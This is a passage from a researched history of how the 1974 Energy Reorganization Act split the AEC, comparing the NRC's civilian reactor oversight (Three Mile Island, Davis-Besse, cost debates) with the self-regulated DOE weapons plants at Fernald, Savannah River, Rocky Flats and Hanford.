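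Congress transferred all of the AEC's functions to the head of ERDA "except as otherwise provided in this Act," and gave licensing and related regulatory work to the NRC. ERDA therefore received, by default, anything that did not count as licensing or related regulation.

| Function | Before January 1975 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing civilian reactors | AEC | NRC |
| Licensing and guarding civilian nuclear materials | AEC | NRC |
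| Safety research to support licensing | AEC, on its development side | NRC, mostly in laboratories owned by ERDA |
| Developing new reactors | AEC | ERDA |
| Enriching uranium | AEC | ERDA |
| Coal, solar and geothermal research | Mainly the Interior Department and the National Science Foundation | ERDA |
| Designing and making nuclear weapons | AEC | ERDA |
| Judging the safety of the weapons plants | AEC | ERDA |
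| Developing reactors for Navy ships | AEC, with the Navy | ERDA, with the Navy |

A single administrator ran ERDA and answered to the President. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners on much the same terms as the AEC's. The President appoints them for five years with Senate confirmation, and under the Act may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Three commissioners make a quorum, and Congress added a rule that no more than three may belong to the same party.

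Congress also wrote three offices into the law so that the commissioners could not easily merge them or deprive them of resources. One licenses reactors, one handles the safety and security of nuclear materials, and one does research. The Senate committee had wanted all three directors to report directly to the commissioners, because in the AEC a single director of regulation stood between the commissioners and nearly all the regulatory work. The committee thought that arrangement had made sense when commissioners were also busy developing reactors, but would make no sense for commissioners whose only job was regulation. The final law allowed an executive director to manage the staff, but he could not stop the three office heads from taking concerns directly to the commissioners.

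The office for nuclear materials grew out of a fear that terrorists could steal material for a bomb. An internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate," partly because the regulatory staff paid less attention to safeguards against theft than to reactor safety. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might make a bomb from 44 pounds of plutonium. The Senate committee recognized that one safety task can crowd out another even in an agency that promotes nothing, so it gave safeguards their own director. The final law combined safeguards and nuclear materials safety in one office but kept them separate from reactor licensing.

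The research office addressed the most serious defect of the AEC's internal separation: the regulators could not order the experiments they needed. The White House bill would have left the experiments with ERDA, which would have set priorities in cooperation with the regulator. The Senate committee thought this too close to the old practice and insisted that the regulator have its own research staff and budget. It expected most of the 54 people in the AEC's reactor safety research office to move to the new commission, and about $53 million of the commission's first $125 million operating budget to go to research.

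This was a real improvement, but it did not make the NRC fully independent. The 54 were managers, and contractors did the experiments, mostly in former AEC laboratories that now belonged to ERDA. The NRC could decide what to test and pay for it, but it still depended on the promoting agency's buildings and often its scientists. Building a second set of nuclear laboratories instead would have been expensive and taken years.

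The law also required more reporting of safety problems. Directors and senior officers of nuclear companies and their suppliers now faced penalties if they knowingly failed to report a serious defect to the NRC, and the NRC had to report abnormal events at licensed plants to Congress every quarter. Given the AEC's experience with the WASH-740 update, a duty to publish bad news was probably as useful as another office. The Senate committee had also wanted the regulator to supply technical studies, including new ones, to citizens who challenged a license, but Congress left that out of the final law.

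### What stayed together

The law removed the AEC's conflict of interest only on the civilian side. ERDA took over both the weapons plants and the job of judging their safety. It also took over the naval reactor program and the AEC's Division of Military Application, which was still headed by a serving general or admiral. The Senate committee expected ERDA to do this work "in much the same manner" as the AEC. ERDA had an assistant administrator for environment and safety, but that official and the one in charge of weapons reported to the same administrator.

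Weapons were a major part of ERDA. The planned budget for fiscal year 1975 included $1,542 million for military development and production, slightly more than the $1,453 million for the AEC's civilian energy programs. ERDA also inherited about 85,000 contractor employees in its laboratories, production plants and weapons facilities.

The wording of the Act helps to explain the gap. Congress separated licensing and related regulation from everything else the AEC did, but nobody had ever licensed the weapons plants, so they had no separate regulatory function for Congress to move. Politics also helps to explain it. The public had attacked the AEC largely through license hearings and lawsuits over civilian reactors, and people living near a weapons plant had no such hearings.

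When Congress considered where the weapons program belonged, it focused on who should make the bombs. The Senate committee's bill called for a one-year study of whether to move the military programs to the Defense Department. After such a move, a single department would still have both made the weapons and judged whether the work was safe.

Section 202 of the Act let the NRC license a few government facilities. These included demonstration reactors that ERDA ran as part of a utility's system or used to show that a design was fit for commercial use, though the Act exempted most existing ones. They also included storage facilities for high-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue of used reactor fuel, if the waste came from licensed plants. Long-term storage facilities for ERDA's own high-level waste needed a license too, unless they were part of a research program.

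The Senate committee wanted the regulator to see new reactor types early, so that it would understand them when companies applied to build them, and it thought this would speed up licensing. These exceptions did not rest on a general principle that the government should not judge its own safety. But they do show that Congress was willing to let an outside regulator license government nuclear facilities, including future stores for waste from the weapons program, though not the plants that produced that waste.

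### Dividing the people

The split was harder to carry out than to write into law, because two agencies now needed reactor experts and the country had only one large group of them. The budget office estimated that in fiscal year 1975 ERDA would have 7,124 employees and $4.2 billion, while the NRC would have about 1,900 employees and $140 million. The Department of Energy (2025) quotes its chief historian, Eric Boyle, as saying that the national laboratories were central to the change from the AEC to ERDA. The laboratories gave ERDA scientists whom the NRC could hire by contract but did not control.

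The NRC drew its staff and most of its leaders from the AEC. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, found that four of the first five commissioners had AEC experience. The chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner since 1973, as NRC's *William A. Anders, Chairman* notes. The new agency therefore had people who knew how to review reactors from the start, but they had worked under the old priorities and would now apply the new law. According to a short history by the NRC, the precedence the AEC gave to its military and promotional duties had "undermined public confidence in its safety program." A new name would not restore that confidence by itself. A law review article, *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, soon raised the question of whether the NRC would protect the public interest.

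### The Joint Committee and the 1980s

Congress had separated the agencies, but the Joint Committee still handled atomic energy bills for both chambers. The NRC therefore answered at first to much the same legislators who had pressed the AEC to build reactors faster. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over legislation, and later that year Congress abolished the committee. In the Senate, the Energy Committee took over civilian nuclear development, the Environment Committee took over civilian regulation, and the Armed Services Committee took the military side. Like the 1974 law, this arrangement separated promotion from regulation on the civilian side but kept weapons production and safety together.

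ERDA lasted less than three years. Congress merged it and two other agencies into the new Department of Energy, effective October 1, 1977. James Schlesinger, the first secretary, ran a department that both made nuclear weapons and oversaw safety at its own plants.

Both of the AEC's successors faced proposals to restructure or abolish them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator. Ronald Reagan campaigned on abolishing the Department of Energy (DOE) and, as president, proposed moving most of its work to the Commerce Department. Congress did neither, and both agencies survived into the early 1980s, where Wellock and Boyle end their history. The division Congress made in 1974 therefore also survived, with civilian reactors under an outside regulator and the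 weapons plants under the department that ran them.

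## Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulate reactors better?

Severe reactor accidents are so rare that counting them reveals little about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated better than the AEC. After a partial meltdown in 1979, American power reactors ran for more than 4,000 reactor-years, into the early 2020s, without another. By the 3/*n* rule that limited the AEC's 1965 estimate, this record shows with 95 percent confidence only that each reactor's annual chance of a meltdown is below about one in 1,300. With 95 reactors running, a risk just under that limit would still mean a meltdown about every fourteen years on average.

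Smaller events happen often enough to count. Engineers track how often reactors shut down unexpectedly, safety systems have to start, and plants come close enough to core damage for the event to be classed as an accident precursor. Two further tests of the regulator itself, drawn from the AEC's record, are whether it will make companies spend or lose money for safety and whether it publishes bad news.

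The NRC could do well on all of these even if the 1974 split was not the reason. Engineers learned from experience, utilities had to operate their reactors more reliably to make money, and a public that had grown suspicious of nuclear power would have put pressure on the AEC too. The NRC also began with reactors that the AEC had approved. On March 22, 1975, two months after the new agency opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, and the operators had to improvise to keep its fuel under water. The NRC had inherited that wiring and now had to find similar weaknesses in dozens of other plants.

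### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused its second reactor to shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators did not realize this, because a gauge they relied on showed plenty of water. They cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water to the reactor, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and the little radioactivity that escaped caused no detectable harm. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important single event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

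President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) quoted a sitting NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected safety as a whole.

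Some of the evidence supports the charge of bias quite well. When a safety problem applied to many plants, the NRC labeled it "generic" and went on licensing individual plants without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for more analysis of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. The NRC staff made this a generic issue and licensed the reactor two years later with the issue still open. As early as 1975, the NRC had also considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but it delayed after the Atomic Industrial Forum objected. The lack of a full display of core temperatures later confused the people trying to bring the Three Mile Island reactor under control. Congress's auditors had also found that the NRC sometimes reduced fines to spare companies financial hardship.

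Other failures would have been just as likely in an agency with no sympathy for the industry. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had also interrupted emergency cooling during an incident with a faulty valve. An NRC publication listed the event under "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. An NRC inspector raised the matter in 1978, made no progress for five months, and then took it to two commissioners. They thought it deserved a closer look, but he met them only a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

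The rules could also be absurd. NRC inspectors ordinarily checked only equipment labeled "safety-related," and the utility made the first decision about what to label. The relief valve that stuck open lacked the label because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve lacked the label because the relief valve was in front of it. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the reactor had finished an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment.

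The NRC also hired Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer, to run a separate inquiry. He put more of the blame on weak management at the NRC and in the industry. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes Rogovin's warning that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation, "it could happen again." Rogovin's diagnosis matters for judging the split because taking promotion away from an agency does not ensure that it is managed well.

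The Kemeny Commission also shared Justice Douglas's objection to two-step licensing, which the 1974 law had left in place. Companies were now spending hundreds of millions of dollars on construction before the full safety review.

### The reforms and the industry's own inspectors

President Carter kept the five commissioners but in 1980 gave their chairman more control over the staff. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year while it decided what to change. It then required better operator training, clearer information in control rooms, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. It stationed inspectors permanently at every site and set up an office to study operating experience, including future warnings like the one from Davis-Besse.

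In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and chose a retired admiral from Rickover's nuclear navy to run it. INPO sends teams of engineers, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to watch how people run a plant. It grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and insurers consider the grades when setting premiums. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them.

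INPO could therefore also explain the later improvements. It began its work in the same years as the NRC's reforms, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO made a large difference, but that its influence partly depended on the NRC. His best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had complained to the plant's owner for years, but the company did little until March 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the top two soon left.

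INPO is also less open than a public regulator because it keeps its plant evaluations confidential. During the dispute over licensing the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, the NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, told a House subcommittee that he had not read INPO's reports on the plant and knew of nobody at the agency who had. Secrecy may help engineers speak frankly with colleagues, but it leaves people near the plant dependent on a regulator that may know less than the industry.

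### Was the NRC too close to the industry?

In 1985 the commissioners limited their own power to order "backfits," or changes at plants they had already licensed. The staff now had to show that a change would make the plant substantially safer and was worth its cost. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1987 because it could have let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. Adequate protection is the legal minimum for nuclear safety, and it means reasonable assurance that a plant will not endanger the public, not zero risk. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 so that cost counted only for improvements beyond that minimum.

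*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes a commissioner who complained in 1985 that he knew of no other agency "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities." POGO also counted 62 high-priority generic safety issues since 1984 and found that the NRC had closed 33 of them without requiring anything of plant owners. That number is hard to interpret, because engineers sometimes study a possible danger and find that it is small. But POGO was right to look at these issues, because the Kemeny Commission had found that the NRC was classifying problems as generic to put off hard decisions.

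House Democrats made the broadest accusation in *NRC coziness with industry* (1988), a report by the House Subcommittee on General Oversight and Investigations that they completed in December 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*, they accused the NRC of acting as an advocate for the industry and yielding to "ultimatums" after closed meetings with its leaders. They also said that the NRC had left the industry to deal with drug use by plant workers, and that senior staff had undermined an investigation into wrongdoing at a utility. They accused Commissioner Thomas Roberts of destroying evidence about documents leaked to a Louisiana utility, and asked President Reagan to fire him. Roberts denied the accusation.

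The subcommittee adopted these findings, which contained few new disclosures, by three votes to two, with both Republicans opposed. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, answered that nine of the country's 108 licensed plants were then shut down for safety deficiencies. This fairly answers the claim that the NRC would not impose costs, since a shutdown can cost a reactor's owner a great deal of money every day. But a regulator can be strict with the worst plants and still trust the others too much. An industry lobbyist complained that the NRC was unpredictable and that this made things harder for utilities, but either a captured or a hostile agency could be unpredictable.

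Republicans and Democrats agreed that someone outside the NRC's chain of command should investigate misconduct there. Congress gave the agency an independent inspector general in 1989, and in 2002 the inspector general's office investigated the NRC's most controversial safety decision.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the lid of a reactor. In reactors of this general type, dozens of tubes called nozzles, most of them for control rods, pass through the steel lid, or vessel head. If a crack goes all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor can blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked the owners of all 69 such reactors how they would check for cracks. It wanted the owners of the twelve that seemed most at risk to inspect them by December 31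 or explain why they could safely wait.

By late November, Davis-Besse was the only plant whose owner had not agreed to an early inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown on March 30, 2002. All six reactors of similar design had cracks, so the staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The head of the reactor office wrote that without an inspection he could not assure adequate protection of the public. The NRC's lawyers found no legal problem with the order, and on November 21 the staff sent it to the commissioners.

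The NRC never issued the order. According to the inspector general's account, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Bell, 2002), a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's nuclear president about the order around November 27 and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. By that afternoon the company had sent a list, offering to shut down on February 16, six weeks earlier than planned, run the reactor slightly cooler, and take extra precautions in case of an accident.

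The next day, 12 to 16 NRC employees discussed the offer for several hours. Three voted to go ahead with the shutdown order. A manager then asked more narrowly whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before February 16, and everyone agreed it was not. The three dissenters told the head of the reactor office that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. When the staff briefed the commissioners' assistants on November 30, they acknowledged that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five principles for using risk estimates in safety decisions.

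FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on February 16 and found cracks in five nozzles. In March its workers also found that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six inches of ordinary steel in the lid. Nobody at the NRC had been looking for such a hole. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held the water in, and the lining had begun to bulge.

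Bell, the inspector general, concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. The head of the reactor office had told investigators that if the NRC could maintain safety and still reduce the burden on a company, "we should take that business case into consideration." Reducing unnecessary regulatory burden was by then one of the NRC's official performance goals. Bell also thought that the staff had begun to demand proof that a reactor was unsafe before ordering a shutdown, when the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe. Some staff worried about defending a shutdown in court, but FirstEnergy's nuclear president had told the head of the reactor office that the company would close the plant voluntarily if it got a telephone call saying the NRC's experts were not convinced.

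The five commissioners rejected most of this. Their chairman answered in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had considered cost only after agreeing that the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern. He wrote that the August request had always allowed an owner to justify a later date, and that the nozzle cracks fell within the range the staff had predicted. The NRC had taken a year to document why it let the plant run, and the commissioners accepted only that the staff should have done so sooner and made sure that it fully understood the company's offer.

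Meserve was right that it is unfair to judge the decision by a hole the staff did not know about. The hole had probably been growing for years, so six weeks made little difference to its size. But his claim that safety came first depends on how well the staff had estimated the risk. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reported that expert consultants had found serious flaws in the NRC's estimate, which was too low and still exceeded the risk the agency generally accepted. GAO concluded that the decision process "lacks credibility," partly because the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft was not a balanced account of the agency's actions.

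The failure to notice the corrosion was more serious than the delay. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but did not recognize what it meant or fully report it. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million to settle with the Justice Department.

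After the discovery, the NRC behaved like a strict regulator. It kept the Davis-Besse plant closed for two years. An internal team made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. The public also learned about the dispute fairly quickly. An NRC official described the Davis-Besse votes in print after thirteen months, whereas outsiders waited eight years to see drafts of the WASH-740 update that AEC officials argued over in 1965.

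### What the safety figures show

The NRC's own figures improved over the same period. A "scram" is a sudden reactor shutdown. In an automatic scram, instruments detect a problem and shut down the reactor without an operator. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives these averages per reactor.

| Fiscal year | Automatic scrams | Times safety systems started |
|---|---|---|
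| 1999 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 2000 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 2001 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2002 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2003 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2004 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 2005 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2006 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2007 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 2008 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Automatic scrams fell by more than half in ten years. The jump in 2003 is at least partly due to the blackout that August, which tripped nine American reactors. Reactors had already improved a good deal before 1999. The NRC notes that safety systems have started far less often since 1985, and according to a backgrounder on its site, significant events have averaged almost zero a year for more than 25 years. Workers also receive much less radiation than they did in 1985.

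The improvement later slowed. NRC staff told the commissioners that they had found no significant trend in accident precursors between 2003 and 2012. Dean (2016), in *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program*, also found no significant worsening. That was the last such paper, because the NRC ended the program as part of a wider review of its work. According to the NRC's *Industry Trends* page, other reviews would catch the same problems. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by the trade website NukeWorker, lists 464 automatic scrams from 2011 into 2026, or about 0.3 per reactor per year, roughly the same as in 2008.

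The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, also saw a positive trend, counting 19 "near misses" in 2010 and 11 in 2014. It defined a near miss as a problem that could make core damage at least ten times more likely and that led the NRC to send a special inspection team.

These figures are good evidence that reactors became more reliable, but weaker evidence that the NRC was the cause. A scram stops a reactor from earning money, so its owner would want fewer of them even without a regulator. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and much of the work behind this increase also made them safer. The figures also may not reflect a danger that develops slowly, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which the NRC later estimated had carried about a six in 1,000 chance of core damage. The NRC calls an event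 a significant precursor if that chance is at least one in 1,000.

### Did the NRC make reactors too expensive?

An agency that promotes a technology may play down its dangers, but one that only regulates may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident and will not thank it for a reactor that gets built. Devanney thinks this gives the NRC an incentive to overregulate, and objects that Rogovin assumed an accident with no detectable radiation harm was intolerable. When reactors were not built, utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people, but the NRC's job did not include judging the coal plants that might replace a reactor.

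Criticism of the NRC as slow and overly cautious has grown more popular as demand for electricity has risen. ProPublica reported in 2026 that American companies had completed only three reactors in the previous 25 years, and that many supporters of nuclear power blame regulators. The most prominent include the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who both have money in nuclear companies. Others blame the difficulty of financing such large projects. More moderate critics point out that the NRC wrote its rules for large water-cooled reactors, and that some make little sense for small ones. For example, a fence of a certain height may be pointless around an underground reactor.

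In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed constantly changing safety rules for the entire fourfold increase, after inflation, in the cost of building an American reactor. He found that construction time grew from about seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980, which roughly doubled the cost, and that more labor and materials doubled it again. Changing a rule during construction is especially expensive, because workers may have to tear out what they have just built. But Cohen probably attributed too much of the increase to the rules. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973 and interest rates rose, so some utilities delayed reactors that they no longer needed or could not pay for.

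Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compiled the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Their figures exclude interest, so they reflect less of the cost of delays. In the United States, the cost of reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident rose from under $1,000 per kilowatt to around $2,000, in 2010 dollars. Those finished after the accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. The accident and the rules that followed it probably added a great deal to the cost of plants that were half built at the time. But costs had begun to rise steeply while the AEC was still both promoting and regulating reactors, so separating the two roles cannot have started the increase. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that leaving out interest hides one of the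 main costs of a slow project. Including it would make the American record look worse, but would not show who caused the delays.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), the most detailed study, attributes less of the rise in American construction costs to regulation. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervising workers, not from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation's share is hard to separate from the other causes, though, because some of the extra engineers and supervisors were there to show that the work met the NRC's rules.

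In a more recent case, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008, and the NRC approved them in 2012 under a single license that replaced the old two-step procedure. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The four-year wait for a license was long, but most of the delay and nearly all of the overrun came later, from unfinished designs, badly made parts and the main contractor's bankruptcy. Licensing can be a greater burden for a small company with a new design. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its application before the NRC's staff approved the design in 2020.

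The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the charge. NRC rules made reactors more expensive, perhaps much more so for those under construction in 1979, and its reviews are a real obstacle to new designs. But these studies measure the effect of regulation, not the effect of separating it from promotion, and an AEC facing the same accident and the same angry public would have tightened its rules too. Utilities had also canceled dozens of orders before Three Mile Island, when they realized they had overestimated demand for electricity.

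### What separation changed

Separation changed the reasons an official could give for taking a risk. In 1956 Harold Vance could vote for the Fermi permit for the sake of the reactor program. In 2001 the NRC's managers were also under pressure to let a reactor run, but they had to argue that it was safe enough. An inspector general or an auditor could test that argument, and both did. The NRC also used its power to close plants, as at Peach Bottom. Nobody outside the Department of Energy had the same power over the weapons plants.

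Separation did less to change where the regulator got its information. Unlike the AEC's regulators, the NRC could order its own experiments, but it still learned much of what it knew about an operating reactor from the company running it, which lost money whenever the reactor shut down. FirstEnergy supported its case for delay with photographs of the Davis-Besse lid from earlier inspections. The NRC's staff thought the photographs were too poor to justify an exception, but the agency still let the reactor run for six more weeks without seeing the lid for itself.

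## What happened in the weapons plants that the 1974 law left to regulate themselves?

The AEC had been responsible for both the weapons plants and the reactors, but Congress gave only the reactors an outside overseer, the NRC. At the weapons plants, ERDA, and from 1977 DOE, kept the AEC's system, in which the agency's safety staff wrote orders and put them into the contracts of the companies that ran the plants. According to Offenhauer, the companies tended to treat these orders as goals to reach over time. DOE could in theory cancel a contract over safety, but it depended on the same companies to make its weapons.

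The plants also lost an outside reviewer in the split. Under the AEC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had periodically checked the government's production reactors, which made plutonium and tritium for weapons. The committee moved to the NRC in 1975 and from then on worked almost entirely on commercial plants.

### After Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island allows a fairly direct comparison of the NRC and DOE, because both could learn from it. While the NRC was rewriting its rules on training and emergency planning, DOE asked a committee led by John Crawford, one of its own senior officials, to assess DOE's reactors. The committee reported in March 1981 that DOE had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements, had no department-wide program for applying the lessons of the accident, and lagged behind the industry in setting standards for reactor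 operators. It also found that DOE's headquarters nuclear safety staff had shrunk from 17 people in 1976 to four, only two of whom had much experience with reactors.

Auditors found similar gaps at the other plants. GAO's *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1981) reported that DOE still based its emergency planning on a canceled ERDA directive. Of the sites the auditors examined, only Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado, had told its neighbors what to do if radioactive material escaped. During a realistic drill at one site, the contractor found that 80 percent of the time it could not have accurately determined where contaminated air was moving.

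DOE was also slow to find out which of its old buildings were dangerous. In 1976 ERDA had told its contractors to write a safety analysis for each existing nuclear facility, listing the hazards and how to control them. Five years later, 45 facilities with moderate or high hazards under a single field office still had no approved analysis. At Savannah River, a large site in South Carolina, the contractor had written all of its analyses, but DOE had not approved about 19 of them. At their current pace, DOE staff would have needed 28 years to finish. To speed up the reviews, local managers assigned more staff time and made the reviews less thorough.

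Some of these gaps had consequences. In August 1976 a chemical explosion at Hanford contaminated five workers with radioactive americium, and one of them received the largest dose of alpha radiation anyone had survived. The contractor had analyzed the process, but not the way workers actually ran it. In October 1980 a container of radioactive scrap at Hanford caught fire and blew apart. The contractor had listed that kind of work as needing an analysis but not done one, and investigators thought an analysis might have prevented the accident.

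DOE objected that the auditors had misunderstood its approach to safety. It also argued that the NRC, which GAO wanted to review some of the plants, lacked expertise in DOE's technology (GAO 1982). This objection was reasonable, since a plutonium workshop has little in common with a power reactor. DOE responded to some of the criticism, and GAO's *DOE's Safety and Health Oversight Program at Nuclear Facilities Could Be Strengthened* (1983) credits it with many specific improvements, although deficiencies remained. The NRC also had more reason than DOE to act quickly, because the accident had happened at a plant it licensed.

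### Fernald

The Fernald plant in Ohio processed uranium for the weapons program. In the 1970s the government considered closing it and stopped investing in it, so the equipment became obsolete. When production goals rose in the early 1980s, the plant had to meet them with that equipment. In *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense Complex*, Peach (1987) testified for GAO that, according to DOE's own documents, Fernald's managers emphasized production over their workers' safety and health.

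The plant shut down in December 1984, after DOE disclosed that the ventilation system had released excessive amounts of uranium dust over three months. Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who later sponsored a bill for an outside overseer, began investigating in 1985. His hearings brought out a much longer history:

- More than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over about three decades.
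- Nobody could document the whereabouts of another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enriching uranium.
- The plant had released five million kilograms of mixed radioactive and hazardous waste into pits and swamps, from which it could seep into groundwater.
- About 200,000 barrels and canisters held waste that nobody had precisely identified.

The 337 tons are uranium missing from the records rather than a measured leak, and bad bookkeeping over thirty years could account for some of it. But because managers cannot say where the uranium went, they cannot show that it stayed in the plant. The AEC oversaw the plant for most of those three decades, so the totals are better evidence about self-regulation in general than about what happened after 1974. The worn-out equipment of the 1980s and the dust release of 1984 are evidence about the later period.

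### The Savannah River reactors

The chemical company Du Pont ran the Savannah River reactors for DOE. The reactors were the country's only source of new tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes nuclear weapons more powerful. Tritium decays by about 5 percent a year, so the weapons need regular resupply.

Like civilian reactors, these reactors needed emergency cooling to carry away the heat left after a shutdown. Running a reactor at higher power leaves more of this heat, so a cooling system that is adequate at one power level may be too weak at a higher one. In an environmental statement about the site's L-reactor, the Department of Energy (1984) assured readers that the emergency system could completely cool the core after the worst leak anyone could hypothesize.

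Two years later a review raised doubts about whether the system could prevent a meltdown, and Du Pont cut the reactors' power by 26 percent. According to GAO's *Management and Safety Issues Concerning DOE's Production Reactors at Savannah River, S.C.* (1987), the reactors had by then run for about six years at a power level that might have been unsafe in an accident. A Senate committee concluded more firmly that from 1979 to 1986 they had run well above the power that their emergency cooling could handle. By 1988 DOE allowed them to run at only about half their design power.

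No pipe broke during those years, so nobody learned whether the cooling would have failed. But DOE's 1984 assurance was at best far too confident, and critics told Congress that DOE reduced the power only under pressure from the Senate and a National Academy of Sciences panel. Savannah River had no public hearings like the ones in which critics of the AEC's civilian cooling rules had been able to question the AEC's experts.

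DOE's stated policy was that its facilities should be at least as safe as comparable commercial ones, but it could not show that they were. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) notes that Du Pont had not made a detailed comparison with commercial criteria since 1967. When DOE checked the Savannah River reactors against 55 commercial design practices in 1987, they fell short on 16. For example, nobody had qualified the computers that triggered the backup shutdown system to withstand an earthquake. Du Pont also inspected the reactor tanks for cracks by eye, although the NRC and the nuclear industry preferred ultrasonic testing, which can find cracks the eye would miss.

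### Rocky Flats and the Hanford tanks

In 1969, a fire in a plutonium building at Rocky Flats released radioactive material and exposed workers and people living nearby. The AEC was still in charge, so the fire is evidence about the AEC rather than the 1974 law, but it gave the AEC's successors a clear warning about the site. They later tried to move the work into a new building that would expose workers to less radiation and reduce the danger to the public from earthquakes and high winds. Design problems kept the new building from ever becoming fully operational, and in 1987 DOE was still processing plutonium in the old buildings. Peach estimated that repairing the new building could cost $450 million.

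At Hanford, underground tanks held much of the weapons program's liquid high-level waste. Chemical reactions in the tanks produced hydrogen, and Robert Alvarez, an aide to Glenn, warned that it could build up and explode if the ventilation failed. A waste tank at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium site, had already exploded in 1957, contaminating several hundred square miles and forcing 11,000 people to leave. John Mansfield, a later vice chairman of the Board, told Offenhauer that people had known about the danger at Hanford for nearly a decade.

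No Hanford tank exploded, and Alvarez could not show how likely an explosion was. But DOE had not properly analyzed what was in the tanks, so it had no basis for reassuring him.

### What happened to internal and outside advice?

The government had received advice about these dangers. In the late 1950s the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said that a containment dome was "essential" for the N-reactor, a new plutonium reactor at Hanford. The AEC finished the reactor in 1963 without one. Yet the AEC, advised by the same committee, expected companies to put containment around their power reactors, while it needed no license for its own reactors.

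In 1966 the Trumble report called for major safety reforms in the weapons program. Officials kept it from the public for 21 years, more than half of them after the AEC was gone.

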